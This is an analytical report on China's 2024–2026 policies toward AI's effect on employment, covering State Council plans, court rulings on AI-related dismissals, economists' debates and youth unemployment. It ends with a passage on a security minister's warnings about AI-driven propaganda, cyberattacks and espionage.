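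In its August 2025 opinions on AI Plus, the campaign to spread AI through the economy, the State Council called for more training in AI skills and stronger assessment of employment risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*. "Risk" is a stronger word than "impact", and the State Council used it even in a document meant to get more companies using AI.

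### From responding to adapting

On January 27, 2026, the labour ministry said at a press conference that it would produce a document on responding to AI's impact and promoting employment. Cui Pengcheng, the ministry's spokesman, promised an employment-friendly model of development, Huanqiu reported. His colleague Zhai Tao described five training campaigns for the year, including ones in AI skills, elderly care and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and small aircraft.

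In March the national legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, whose goals include increasing job creation from AI and responding to AI's impact on employment. The pairing follows the same pattern as the phrase "integrate development and security".

The draft Government Work Report that Premier Li Qiang delivered to the same meeting began by stating that China had added 12.67 million urban jobs in 2025, that urban unemployment had averaged 5.2%, and that Chinese AI was among the most advanced in the world. It also promised more effective measures to promote employment and entrepreneurship by adapting better to AI, according to Xinhua's summary in *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026).

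"Adapt" replaced "respond to the impact" as the headline phrase, and it appears again in the June employment plan and in the title of the October guidelines. It is gentler because it suggests a change that is coming anyway and may do people good, rather than a disaster such as a flood or an epidemic. But the new wording probably reflects a change in presentation more than a change of mind. Li Zhong, a vice minister of labour, was still promising to "actively address the impact" of AI at a press conference on October 10, and the measures became more protective during the months when the headline wording became more positive.

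The Politburo said less at its economic meeting on April 28, 2026, where it called for a stronger employment-first policy, full implementation of AI Plus and better governance of AI. Zhu and Du report these as separate items in *China Politburo Signals Policy Support Focused on Jobs, AI, and Consumption*. Zhang Jun, chief economist at China Galaxy Securities, was the one who connected them, saying that efficiency gains from AI were changing companies' demand for workers just as a record 12.7 million students were about to graduate. Politburo members may well have made the same connection in private, but in public they endorsed rapid adoption and high employment without suggesting that the two might conflict.

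### The June 2026 employment plan

On June 17 the State Council issued its employment plan for 2026 to 2030. The plan's title uses the phrase "employment-first strategy" instead of the "employment promotion" of earlier plans, a change that Caixin Global's *China's New Jobs Plan Zeros In on AI, Youth Employment* (2026) describes as an upgrade. The plan repeats Xi's statement that employment bears on lasting order and peace, and sets a bottom line that large-scale unemployment must not occur during the five years.

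The plan presents AI as both a source of jobs and a risk to employment. Under the fourth of its 32 measures, officials are to push AI Plus, help people start businesses based on AI, explore new ways for people and machines to work together, and strengthen the job-creation effect. This measure does not mention job losses. The 31st covers research into how AI, population ageing and changes abroad affect employment. Under the 32nd, officials are to improve a system for warning of and handling employment risks from AI, and to respond jointly to the labour disputes that may follow.

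Foreign outlets therefore interpreted the plan differently. Reuters' *China issues five year employment plan vows to keep job market stable* mentioned AI only as a way to strengthen job creation and public services. RANE's *China Plans to Stabilize Employment in an Age of Change* (2026) described a plan to use AI to boost employment while minimizing job losses, at a time when Beijing also wanted to calm social discontent. *China’s new five-year plan makes tracking AI’s hit to jobs a national priority*, from the technology site The Next Web, went furthest, calling the plan a quiet admission that winning the AI race could put many people out of work.

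The plan does mention the risk, as The Next Web says, but "national priority" overstates it, because research into AI's effect on jobs is one clause in one measure near the end of a long document. The plan's clearest protection for jobs is its third measure, which isn't specific to AI. It tells officials to be careful about introducing policies that would clearly shrink employment, and to use the number of jobs a project creates as an important reference when they plan investment. Taken literally, this would apply to a subsidy for automation. Officials who explained the plan to *Science and Technology Daily* said that the pressure to keep employment stable had never gone away and that structural problems kept appearing, but the paper reported only the positive measures on AI.

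### The October 2026 guidelines

The State Council's General Office issued guidelines dated October 16 and published a week later. They seem to be the document that the labour ministry had promised in January. If so, the document now ranks higher than one issued by the ministry, because the General Office issues documents to every province and ministry with the cabinet's consent. The guidelines' title, in Xinhua's Chinese announcement, is about adapting to AI and helping to build employment-friendly development. They contain 18 tasks in six areas.

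The guidelines are "opinions" (*yijian*), a type of document that instructs lower officials. They create no offences or penalties and set no deadlines or numerical targets. A provincial governor who ignores them may get into trouble with superiors, but a company that ignores them breaks the law only if its conduct is already illegal. The table lists the main instructions in the full text and how binding they are in each area.

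| Area | Main instructions | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Job creation (tasks 1–4) | Build up core AI industries in the east and data labelling and device-making inland; support small firms and start-ups; recognise new occupations | Officials, in general terms. Companies receive support and have no duties |
| Employment-friendly adoption (5–7) | Find new work in traditional industries; slow the replacement of workers; assess job risks | Officials must assess some projects. Companies are free to ignore the advice on notice and support |
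| Skills (8–9) | Change university courses, add AI "micro-majors", train graduates, migrant workers and the unemployed | Mostly encouragement to universities and local governments |
| Employment services (10–12) | Use AI to match people with policies and vacancies; help displaced workers; pay unemployment insurance | Officials, under rules that already exist |
| Rights and social insurance (13–15) | Enforce labour law, curb abuse of algorithms, widen insurance, adjust pay systems | Companies, but only through existing law. Joining a pension scheme is encouraged |
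| Monitoring and response (16–18) | Share data, survey AI's effects, prepare contingency plans | Ministries and local governments |

The strongest new duty, in task 7, covers AI projects in fields where companies need official permission to enter the market. If such a project could seriously harm employment, officials have to assess the job risks when they review it, and government departments have to organise help for workers who need to move. The guidelines give no examples, but a driverless taxi service would be an obvious candidate, since it needs permits and replaces drivers. For projects in all other fields, officials should make assessments "in light of actual conditions", which leaves the decision to them.

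Zhang and Fan (2026), in *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*, write that the plan directs officials to assess job risks before approving high-impact projects. This requirement is weaker than it may sound in English. The State Council doesn't tell officials to reject or delay any project, whatever the assessment finds, and it doesn't define a large blow to jobs. The consequence it attaches to the assessment is help for the workers. A city that wants robotaxis could assess the risk, offer the drivers a training course and still approve the project.

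Task 6 is the most interesting for ranking the leaders' concerns because it addresses the speed of AI adoption. Under it, officials should first promote AI in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. In labour-intensive industries, they should be careful about the scope, intensity and pace of adoption, and reduce the impact on workers as far as possible. The official English summary, Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026), uses the phrase "mitigate job displacement". The Chinese verb, *jianhuan*, can also mean "slow down", which fits the passage on pace.

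However, the State Council doesn't name the industries or set a maximum pace. Its instruction will matter most where officials have some control, for example over subsidies, state-owned companies and pilot projects. It will have very little effect on a private clothing factory that buys an AI system with its own money.

The same task includes the idea of an "unemployment buffer period", in which a company that adopts AI on a large scale would tell the affected workers in advance and help them move to other jobs. The State Council only encourages companies to explore setting up such a system, and it doesn't specify how long the buffer should last, whether workers would stay on the payroll, or who would pay. Chinese courts have separately limited companies' freedom to dismiss people simply because AI can do their work, and for now those rulings constrain employers more than the buffer period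 does.

Under task 12 of the guidelines, people who lose their jobs get career advice, training, introductions to employers and help with starting a business. They also get unemployment insurance, promptly and in full, if they were insured and meet the existing conditions. This could speed up payment where local offices are slow, but it isn't a new benefit. Task 14 encourages flexible workers and those in newer kinds of work, many of whom find jobs through apps, to join the pension scheme for urban employees. It also expands a trial of injury insurance for some of them. The guidelines don't offer a replacement income, which is the help that would matter most to an uninsured delivery rider whose job disappears.

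A likely reason is that the leaders dislike unconditional support. In the May 2024 speech, Xi said that people should build better lives through hard work and rejected "living off the work of others". Task 15, on income distribution, is mostly about paying AI specialists and other skilled workers properly. It also encourages companies to put more into public-interest AI and open-source communities so that more workers can benefit from the technology. It includes no new tax on the profits of automation and no direct transfer to the people displaced.

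The monitoring tasks are more binding on ministries. Departments are to share data on AI and employment and build models to spot trouble in particular regions and industries. Under task 17, the government will run special surveys of how far AI has spread, which jobs it has created or replaced, and how demand for skills is changing. It will also set up research centres on AI and employment at existing institutions. These instructions suggest that the government doesn't yet have a good measure of how AI is affecting Chinese jobs, so we should be somewhat wary of confident official claims, whether optimistic or pessimistic.

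Task 18 puts AI's employment risks under the existing mechanism for preventing and defusing large-scale unemployment, and calls for contingency plans. It also repeats the June plan's call for officials to respond jointly to AI-related labour disputes. The State Council has decided that AI could plausibly contribute to mass unemployment and that the officials responsible for preventing it should be ready, though it doesn't predict mass unemployment here.

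About a third of the 18 tasks deal directly with people losing work to AI, or with measuring and preparing for that risk. Most of the rest promote AI, train people to use it or employ it in public services. The document starts with job creation and ends with risk. It also tells officials to use publicity to create a good atmosphere for employment and entrepreneurship, so officials' public statements over the next few years will probably be more optimistic than their contingency plans.

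### The argument from history

Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry and information technology, summarized the official case in early 2026. He accepted that AI would cause employment problems in every country, but said that "restructuring does not mean disappearance, and iteration does not mean replacement", according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. He argued that every major technological change from the industrial revolution to the information revolution had made people worry about jobs, but had eventually raised productivity and created new work. He concluded from this history that the problem could be addressed.

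Zhang's ministry is responsible for promoting the AI industry, so we would expect him to take this view. But people well outside his ministry make the same argument. When the labour ministry announced its plans in January, Qiu Chaoyi wrote in a commentary that there was no need to see AI as a monster. He argued that steam engines had replaced carriages and assembly lines had replaced workshops without bringing the feared waves of unemployment. He conceded that AI might take over some standardised, entry-level and general-purpose jobs, but thought this would push the labour market towards better work.

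Officials support the argument with figures on new work. According to Xinhua, China recognised 72 new occupations in the past five years and another 11 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The recruitment platform Maimai reported that new AI-related postings rose by 789% in a year. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because neither source's numbers include the jobs that disappeared. A new occupation such as "AI trainer" may also employ a million people or a few hundred, and the rise in postings on one website could start from a very low base.

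The unemployment figures are better evidence. The urban rate averaged 5.2% in the first eight months of 2026, the same as in 2025, even though companies were adopting AI quickly. AI hasn't yet produced the mass unemployment that some people expected. But the average could still hide young people who never get a first job, or people who lose an office job and end up delivering food.

The main Chinese reply comes from Cai Fang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who warns that AI may create fewer jobs than it destroys, and create them later. In *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Create More and Better Jobs* (2025), he explains why he doesn't expect the benefits to trickle down automatically. A productivity gain produces new jobs only if AI makes production more efficient in practice, the gains reach households as income, and households spend that income on new things. If the gains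 go mainly to the owners of a few companies, the second condition isn't met, and the history of steam engines gives no reason to expect new jobs.

Cai also suggests why AI could differ from earlier automation in China. Economists usually expect companies to invent and buy machines that save whatever is scarce and expensive. In China, that was labour for about two decades. Average real wages there rose by 128% between 2006 and 2021, compared with 57% worldwide, and by 2023 Chinese factories were installing about half of the world's new industrial robots. Cai worries that AI is now so cheap and capable that companies will keep replacing workers out of habit, even where workers are plentiful. That could harm employment for a long time.

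Cai expects many displaced workers to move into less productive services, where they would earn less, and he thinks this would widen inequality. The unemployment rate might barely rise, and Zhang would be right that work hadn't disappeared, but the workers would still be worse off.

The historical record is less reassuring than Zhang's summary. In early industrial Britain, output per worker grew for decades while wages hardly moved, a period that economic historians call the "Engels' pause". Yicai's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that even a lecturer at the Central Party School, Wang Song, has recently discussed it. Wang called it a temporary phase and blamed the way production was organised, not the technology. But a phase that lasts for decades can take up most of a person's working life, and is much longer than a five-year plan.

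Cai opposes holding back AI, and he thinks it could help new businesses start faster, which would shorten the wait for new jobs. He told a conference in 2026 that the effect on employment remained highly uncertain and that the government should prepare before it arrived. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, he links that preparation to reform of social welfare and household registration. Zhang and Cai could both accept that history shows the problem can be addressed. Zhang treats that history as a reason for confidence, while Cai would say the outcome depends on decisions the government hasn't yet made.

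A large study of Chinese job advertisements gives some support to both. *AI 时代的中国劳动力市场* ("China's labour market in the age of AI", 2026) uses 743 million recruitment records from 2022 to April 2026. It breaks 1,267 occupations into about 65,000 standard tasks, and rates work by how exposed it is to large language models and how far it still needs a human alongside the machine. It concludes that AI isn't wiping out jobs, and that employers are instead splitting work into tasks and bundling them into different jobs, which is close to what Zhang meant by restructuring.

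But the same researchers found that AI had caused a shortfall in hiring, after trying to remove the effects of the wider economy and of ups and downs in each industry. AI's effect is hard to separate from that of a weak economy, so any estimate of the shortfall should be treated with caution. The two findings are compatible. If a firm gives four people the work of five and doesn't replace the one who retires, no job title has vanished and nobody has been dismissed. The person who would have been hired loses out and, under the official argument, can only hope that another firm is growing.

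### Danger or adjustment

Officials talk about an individual's job loss as an adjustment and large-scale unemployment as a danger. The State Council offers individuals training, advice and existing insurance, and has a bottom line, a warning system and contingency plans for the country as a whole. Analysts can find plenty of quotations to support either emphasis, which helps to explain why The Next Web saw an admission of danger in the same June plan that Reuters summarised as a programme for creating jobs.

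The position shifted gradually, so the change is hard to date. In 2024 the Central Committee told officials to respond to AI's impact. By August 2025 the State Council had asked officials to assess employment risks. The June 2026 plan added a system for handling those risks, and in October the State Council told officials to watch the pace of adoption in labour-intensive industries. Zhang and Fan see October as when policy began to move from dealing with layoffs after they happen towards limiting them beforehand.

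The biggest change in substance seems to have come in October. The State Council wrote about AI replacing workers and hurting employment, which its June plan hadn't said of AI. More importantly, it asked for caution about the pace of adoption, which goes beyond helping workers adjust. Wei Qijia, a researcher at a centre under the state planning agency, still talks of "short-term transitional pains", Yicai reports, but he also wants to regulate job displacement that doesn't benefit society.

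The shift has gone furthest in the less senior documents. The request to control the pace of AI comes from the General Office of the State Council, with the cabinet's approval. According to the account of its April meeting, the Politburo asked for jobs and for full implementation of AI Plus without mentioning any conflict between them. Xi's published warning about technology and employment, from 2024, is half a sentence about digital transformation. The October guidelines come closest so far to a decision to give up some growth to protect workers, which would count against the view that growth outranks every risk. They will be much better evidence if officials delay a profitable project because of them.

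## Why AI and jobs became a leadership subject

China's leaders may have changed their wording on AI and jobs because the economy was sluggish, and people who lose their jobs or fear losing them spend less. They may also have wanted to prevent unrest. Most of the official wording fits both motives, so it helps to look at the pressures the leaders were under.

### Record numbers of graduates

China's overall unemployment rate was 5.1% in October 2026, below the government's target of about 5.5%, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026).

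Unemployment is much higher among young people. In August, the rate for 16- to 24-year-olds reached 18.9%. *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (Cheng, 2026) reported that this equaled the highest rate since the statistics bureau adopted its current method in 2024. The rate then fell in September and October, according to *国家统计局公布9月份分年龄组失业率数据* (China News Service, 2026) and *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (TMTPost, 2026). The age-group rates exclude students.

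| Urban unemployment, 2026 | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 16–24 | 18.9% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| Ages 25–29 | 7.5% | 7.4% | 7.3% |
| Ages 30–59 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| All ages | 5.3% | 5.2% | 5.1% |

Xiao Ning, an official at the statistics bureau, attributed the summer rise to the graduation season and said it was smaller than the year before. Graduation explains the August peak in youth unemployment, but not why about one in six young people in the labour force still had no job in October, when their unemployment rate was more than four times that of people over 30.

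The education ministry expected a record 12.7 million students to graduate in 2026, 480,000 more than the year before (Zou, 2025, *China to have 12.7 million new college graduates next year*). Wang Xiaoping, the minister of human resources and social security, gave the same figure in March and called young people a valuable talent pool (CGTN, 2026, *China's college graduates to reach 12.7 million in 2026*). The government's target for the year was just over 12 million new urban jobs. The gap between the two numbers gives only a rough idea of the problem, since some graduates go on studying and retirements open up other jobs. An economist quoted in Zuo's *China braces for record 12.7 million graduates entering tight job market* expects the pressure on graduates to reach unprecedented levels over the next decade.

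None of this shows that AI is to blame, and it seems more likely that AI is adding to a problem that a sluggish economy and the growth of universities had already created. The August peak only equalled the earlier record, although the graduating class was larger and companies were using more AI. If AI had been destroying entry-level jobs quickly, the peak would probably have set a new record.

China's leaders have reason to worry even if AI causes little of the graduate unemployment, because graduates who can't find work may blame it anyway. The state is also campaigning to put AI into every industry, so it can't easily claim that it had no part in the technology's spread.

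### How many jobs are exposed

No Chinese study gives a reliable estimate of how many jobs AI will eliminate, not even the large study of job advertisements that found a shortfall in hiring.

An earlier study by Peking University and the recruitment platform Zhaopin, covering 2018 to 2023, found that demand fell for workers highly exposed to AI, such as translators, editors and programmers, and rose for less exposed ones, such as machine operators and machine-learning engineers. Overall, jobs that AI affected or replaced outnumbered the new jobs it created. Lu Yan and Gui Lincui (2025) describe the study in *Impact analysis of artificial intelligence technology on employment and income in China*, an article in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

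"Affected or replaced" is a broad category, since it includes a translator who keeps her job and uses AI every day. The study period also included the pandemic and mostly preceded the technology that worries people now, since ChatGPT only came out in November 2022. The study is decent evidence about which occupations are vulnerable, but weak evidence about how many people AI has put out of work.

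Lu and Gui also cite research on listed Chinese manufacturers, which found that a 1% increase in a company's robots was associated with a 0.18% fall in its demand for labour. The finding covers only the companies themselves, so it doesn't show whether the workers they no longer needed found jobs elsewhere. Factory robots may also be a poor guide to how software that writes reports will affect jobs.

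Writers in the Party press often use global numbers instead. In November 2025, *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper, published an article by Gong Piming, a researcher at a think tank under the state planning agency. The article, translated by Geopolitechs, cites the World Economic Forum's forecast that the world will gain 170 million jobs and lose 92 million by 2030. Even if the forecast is right, China could do much better or much worse than the world as a whole.

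Gong's list of the most exposed workers is more useful than the forecast. It includes software engineers, customer service staff, clerical assistants and junior accountants, and graduates often start out in jobs like these. Gong also says AI is spreading from low-skilled to middle- and high-skilled work. China's leaders have a lot of experience with factory layoffs, but less with a technology that threatens the jobs families hoped their children would get by going to university.

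### The dismissal rulings

The authorities have answered workers' fears most clearly through individual labour disputes. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), a worker surnamed Liu had collected map data by hand for a Beijing company since July 2009. In early 2024 the company switched to automated collection using AI and abolished his department, then dismissed him at the end of the year.

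The company relied on Article 40 of the Labour Contract Law. This article allows a dismissal after a "material change in objective circumstances" if the contract can no longer be performed and the two sides can't agree on new terms, according to L&E Global's *Replacing Employees with AI is an Operational Decision, not Force Majeure* (2026). Under guidance for Beijing's courts and tribunals, which Huanqiu quotes, the change must be one that neither side could have foreseen when they signed. It must also make the main terms impossible to carry out, or grossly unfair to one side, for instance because of the cost. The standard examples are natural disasters and changes in law or policy that force a company to move or stop production.

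The arbitration commission decided that the company's switch to AI didn't meet this test. The company had chosen to adopt AI to compete, so the change was foreseeable and within its control. By dismissing Liu, the company had passed the normal risks of new technology on to him. L&E Global reports that two courts agreed.

By this reasoning, it doesn't matter how good the AI is or how much money it saves. The same argument would apply to any labour-saving machine a company chose to buy, so the commission didn't need a special rule for AI.

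A court in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and several other AI companies are based, reached the same conclusion in a case it published in April 2026. A 35-year-old man surnamed Zhou supervised quality checks on a large language model's answers. In 2025 his employer said the improved model could do the checking itself, and offered him an ordinary post at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, according to DW (2026). He refused, and the company dismissed him. He won at arbitration, in the district court, and on appeal in the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court.

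According to WYSU's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026), the appeal court said the company wasn't downsizing or in difficulty, and that the contract could still be performed. It also said a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable offer. So a company that wants to move a worker whose tasks AI has taken over has to offer a position much closer to the old one.

Caixin Global's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) called this a significant precedent. Other Chinese courts will probably notice it, but they generally aren't bound by one another's rulings. The penalty is also fairly small. Zhou received about 260,000 yuan, twice the normal severance pay but less than the 300,000 yuan he earned in a year. If the AI could do his work at little cost, the company would recover the money within a year. The ruling makes replacing people more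 expensive, but companies that can afford it may still go ahead.

More importantly, the rulings help people who already have jobs. A company can still legally respond to AI by hiring fewer graduates, and a graduate who was never hired has no dismissal to challenge. If replacing staff becomes expensive, companies may even become more reluctant to hire. The rulings therefore do little about graduate unemployment, the most serious unemployment problem the leaders face.

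Officials publicised the cases. On December 26, Beijing's labour bureau released its ten typical disputes of 2025, including Liu's. The next day the state broadcaster CGTN published *AI replacing jobs does not automatically mean workers can be fired* (2025), which opens with a worker asking whether AI will take their job. The Hangzhou court published an article about Zhou in the week of the Labour Day holiday, and Xinhua quoted a lawyer who said that adopting AI doesn't automatically justify ending a contract to cut costs. Ding Ye, a presiding judge at the court, told the media that companies in a competitive market would inevitably use AI to save money, but that workers shouldn't have to bear the risk.

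This publicity could serve either motive. It shows employers what the law requires, which is the usual purpose of publishing typical cases. It also signals to anxious workers that the state will protect them and that they should take their grievances to a tribunal. It doesn't question the spread of AI, which Judge Ding took for granted.

### Disputes outside the courts

In the summer of 2024, taxi drivers in Wuhan complained that driverless taxis run by the technology company Baidu were taking their fares. The argument spread across Chinese social media, but the city kept the driverless taxis in service.

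A dispute like this is more dangerous for the authorities than Liu's or Zhou's. A fleet of driverless cars threatens a whole trade in one city at once, and the drivers can blame a particular company and the officials who gave it a permit. Most office workers who lose their jobs to AI lose them one by one, in different companies, and can pursue their claims alone. The strongest duty in the October 2026 guidelines, an assessment of job risks, covers projects that need official permission. Officials may have had angry drivers in mind, but they also have the most control over these projects, which could explain the choice.

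In early 2026, AI replacing jobs was also one of the main topics among delegates from the official trade unions at Shanghai's annual political meetings, according to a *Workers' Daily* report that Huanqiu carried. Chinese unions are under Party leadership, so this wasn't independent protest, but it shows that people whose job is to tell the Party about workers' complaints thought this one was worth raising.

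The Wuhan taxi dispute can't have first drawn the leadership's attention to employment, however, because Xi had already held the Politburo study session on jobs in May 2024. The Central Committee named AI in its employment opinions about two months after the dispute. The dispute may have influenced that wording, but the Central Committee could just as easily have planned it beforehand.

### Cai Fang's case for changing course

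Cai Fang, the labour economist who doubts that new jobs will appear in time, also has the most developed proposals for what to do. In his July 2024 essay, Cai gives three reasons for thinking AI differs from earlier machines. It can replace people in almost every occupation, and it is improving much faster than earlier technologies did. The third is what he calls a "development paradox". Countries and companies believe they must win the AI race to survive, and the models cost so much to build and run that their makers need to earn the money back, most obviously by helping customers employ fewer people.

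Cai then describes where displaced workers might go. Some jobs will demand more skill, but the people who get them usually aren't the ones who lost the old jobs, and may not even belong to the same generation. Work that people want other people to do, such as the performing arts, will survive, but the amount of it is limited. Society could also redefine employment. Someone who writes without being published counts as unemployed today, but a rich enough country could treat writing as a job and pay for it.

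In his 2025 paper, Cai argues that companies don't have to use AI to replace labour. Labour productivity is output divided by the amount of labour, so a company can raise it by producing more or better goods with the same staff. AI could also serve other aims, such as better health care and elderly care, which would need workers. He therefore wants laws and industrial policy to steer developers and users towards these options. He also wants humans to make or strictly review every decision on mass layoffs, and companies to share responsibility for retraining with the government.

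Cai thinks the government should lean toward workers rather than stay neutral between them and companies, because workers start out weaker than their employers. He borrows an argument from the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know what position they would have in society. Cai thinks they would want to protect the worst off, in case they turned out to be among them.

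Cai's other main proposal is a "Chinese-style welfare state". He wants benefits for everyone, without strict tests of who deserves them, because it will become increasingly hard to tell people who have given up on work from people AI has displaced. He would start free schooling at three or four, when children develop the social and emotional skills that AI lacks. He would give top priority to reforming household registration, the system that ties access to schools and other services to a person's official home. Migrant workers often have to leave their children behind, and he thinks those children lose parental care that no school can replace.

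He also suggests that welfare would weaken the incentive to automate. If the state provided more of what families need, wages could cover less of the cost of living, so labour would be cheaper and companies would have less reason to replace it. He cites data from 118 countries and regions, in which government spending takes a larger share of the economy as incomes rise and household consumption takes a smaller one. This is the least convincing part of his argument, because the data don't show that public services make labour cheap. Rich countries with large public sectors also tend to have high wages, and public services have to be funded through taxes.

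Some of Cai's ideas resemble later policy. In 2024 he wanted the speed at which AI replaces workers to match the speed at which they can retrain, and the October 2026 guidelines call for caution about the pace of adoption. But it's hard to tell who influenced whom. Cai's 2025 paper begins with quotations from Xi, who had already asked for an employment-friendly model of development. The leaders have so far taken up the parts of Cai's programme that cost little, but not universal benefits, which conflict with Xi's views on welfare.

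Lu and Gui go further than Cai on tax. They recommend lower income taxes, higher taxes on capital and a robot tax, and say China could consider a universal basic income once it is rich enough. These proposals appear in a state academy's journal, which shows that scholars can discuss them, but no leader has endorsed them.

### The optimists' reply

Optimists can publish more easily in the Party's newspapers because their argument supports the AI Plus campaign. The *People's Daily* titled a July 2026 feature "Strengthen AI's job-creation effect", repeating an instruction from the five-year plan. According to a summary by Geopolitechs, experts linked to the labour ministry accept that job losses have usually come before job gains, but argue that AI also speeds up the growth of new industries, so the wait for new jobs may be shorter this time. Cai accepts that this is possible.

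Pu Songtao, who heads a research centre on future industries, made the most detailed case that AI can create jobs. His November 2026 article in *Study Times*, *拓展人工智能就业新空间*, is about new areas of AI employment. Pu (2026) admits that the companies that build AI models employ few people directly, with core teams of a few hundred to a few thousand at the leading ones. But he says they can support hundreds of thousands or even millions of flexible jobs through outside developers, testing and crowdsourced data labelling. He expects many more jobs in supplying data and hardware, which could go to poorer inland provinces, and in ordinary industries that adopt AI. He thinks a little training would let workers in those ordinary industries change jobs without changing industries.

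Pu's own examples involve few jobs. One district of Guiyang, a centre of the data-labelling business, has nearly 80 data companies that employ just over 3,000 people. Another *Study Times* article, *系统构建适应人工智能发展的就业支持体系* by Zhong Ziyi (2026), puts the number of data labellers nationwide at 58,000, equal to less than half a percent of one year's graduates.

Job quality is another difficulty. Lu and Gui report that China had about 200 million flexible workers in 2023, only 37% of whom were in social insurance schemes. If AI replaces salaried office jobs with flexible ones, the number of people in work might stay steady while many lose their pensions and their protection against unemployment. The new jobs may not last long either. Zhou, the man in the Hangzhou case, had the sort of job that optimists say AI will create, but he lost it to AI within about three years.

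Zhang (2026), in *10月失业率降到5.1%，就业大局稳住了*, a report for the Beijing News, questions whether growth in high technology will create many jobs. Economic models of how industries buy from one another suggest that high technology creates far fewer jobs than property or services do, and pays out a smaller share of its income in wages. Officials seem aware of the problem, as Zhang quotes their slogan that whoever manages an industry must also manage its employment.

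Some optimists want stronger protection for workers than the government has offered. Zhong expects AI to increase jobs overall, but proposes that companies report the expected effects on jobs before major AI investments, and that officials consider these reports when awarding subsidies. Zhong also wants a buffer period during which workers stay on the payroll and retrain, with companies and the state sharing the costs. This is more specific than the voluntary buffer period in the October guidelines.

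### What the public thinks

International polls usually find that Chinese people like AI. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked more than 23,000 adults in 32 countries whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, compared with 39% in the United States. These results seem to count against the view that public anxiety explains what China's leaders say.

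But people answer differently when the question is about their own work. More than half of the employed people Zhaopin polled worried that AI or robots would replace them in their current jobs, according to Lu and Gui. The two polls are compatible, because an accountant can enjoy using a chatbot at home and still fear that her employer will replace her with one.

Neither poll is very reliable. Ipsos surveys people online and says its Chinese respondents are more urban, better educated and richer than the general population. Lu and Gui don't give Zhaopin's sample size or exact question, and a recruitment platform may reach many people already worried about work. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology the state promotes heavily. That would inflate the enthusiasm in the Ipsos poll but probably have less effect on answers about a person's own job.

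Even if the enthusiasm is real, it is weak evidence about the risk of unrest. A few thousand drivers in one city, or a few hundred thousand graduates without work, would hardly change a national poll, but they could cause the authorities serious trouble. The leaders may also want to protect the optimism, because AI Plus depends on ordinary people being willing to use the technology. Still, the polls count against the idea that the leaders are responding to a general public backlash against AI. The leaders seem to be preparing for a problem they expect in particular groups.

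Chinese writers separate the economic danger from the political one less neatly than foreign analysts do. Gong ties employment to economic and social stability and to "long-term national governance". Lu and Gui warn that if AI widens the gap between rich and poor, the same loss of income could both set social classes against each other and leave the middle class with too little money to spend.

The leaders' choice of remedies gives a better idea of what they want, and it points towards a concern with order. If weak spending were their main concern, they would have good reason to give displaced workers money, as Cai suggests, because people with low incomes spend most of what they get. Instead, they have preferred training, job placement, warning systems and a promise to prevent large-scale unemployment. These measures keep people occupied and give officials early notice of trouble, but add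 little to household incomes. Xi's objection to welfare could also explain this choice.

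## AI as a threat to political order and public opinion

On September 13, 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on the dangers of AI in *China Cyberspace*, the magazine of China's internet regulator, the CAC. His ministry controls China's intelligence services and secret police (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, called the article one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about AI so far.

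The article is the clearest official statement of the fear that AI could help the Party's enemies turn the public against the Party. That fear matters a great deal to the order-first reading. But Caixin's copy shows that Chen alone signed the article, so it reflects his ministry's view more than Xi's.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen begins with AI's value to China and turns to its risks only afterwards. He lists eight aspects of Xi's thinking on AI. In David Cowhig's translation (2026), the first is that AI is a strategic technology that China must build into its national development. The second makes innovation the main driving force and security the "baseline requirement".

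The first risk is to political security. Chen writes that "hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives are abusing generative AI to fake audio and video, generate text and pictures, and run automated accounts. He calls the accounts an "intelligent water army", after the Chinese slang for people paid to flood the internet with comments. He says these tools let China's enemies produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk, spread harmful information and stir up hostility. He describes this as opinion warfare and cognitive warfare, and says it directly threatens China's political system and ideology.

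Before AI, the Party's opponents could already invent a rumour, doctor a photograph and pay people to repeat the story, but each step took time and money. Chen argues that AI has removed most of that time and expense. In his introduction to the translation, Cowhig adds that the new propaganda is also harder to stop because it is varied and seems to come from humans. Censors can find copies of a single post with a simple search, but they have much more trouble finding ten thousand differently worded posts that each seem to come from a different angry citizen. Such posts can also make a rare opinion look popular.

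The mechanism is plausible, but Chen gives no example of a campaign, a rumour or a culprit. His only figures are that more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026, and that Chinese AI use had passed 140 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. These figures don't measure how much propaganda people are making with AI, only how widely it is used.

"Harmful information" is also a broad term in Chinese regulation. It could cover both a fake video of a massacre and a sincere essay in favour of free elections that the writer polished with a chatbot. Many foreign governments would share Chen's concern about the video but not the essay.

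Chen's second risk is cyberattack. He cites two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that AI has made software flaws much easier to find and exploit. He writes that some countries and organisations can now find flaws in bulk, link them together automatically and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure. Martin notes that Chen does not claim anyone has used either model against China.

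The third is espionage. Foreign agencies use AI to gather and sift state data, trade secrets and personal information, and Chinese users help them by typing sensitive material into foreign AI products. Chen also mentions "lobster" agents, the Chinese nickname for OpenClaw and similar tools, which became popular in early 2026 and can operate a person's computer for them. He worries that somebody else could take over the tool and use it to control the computer.

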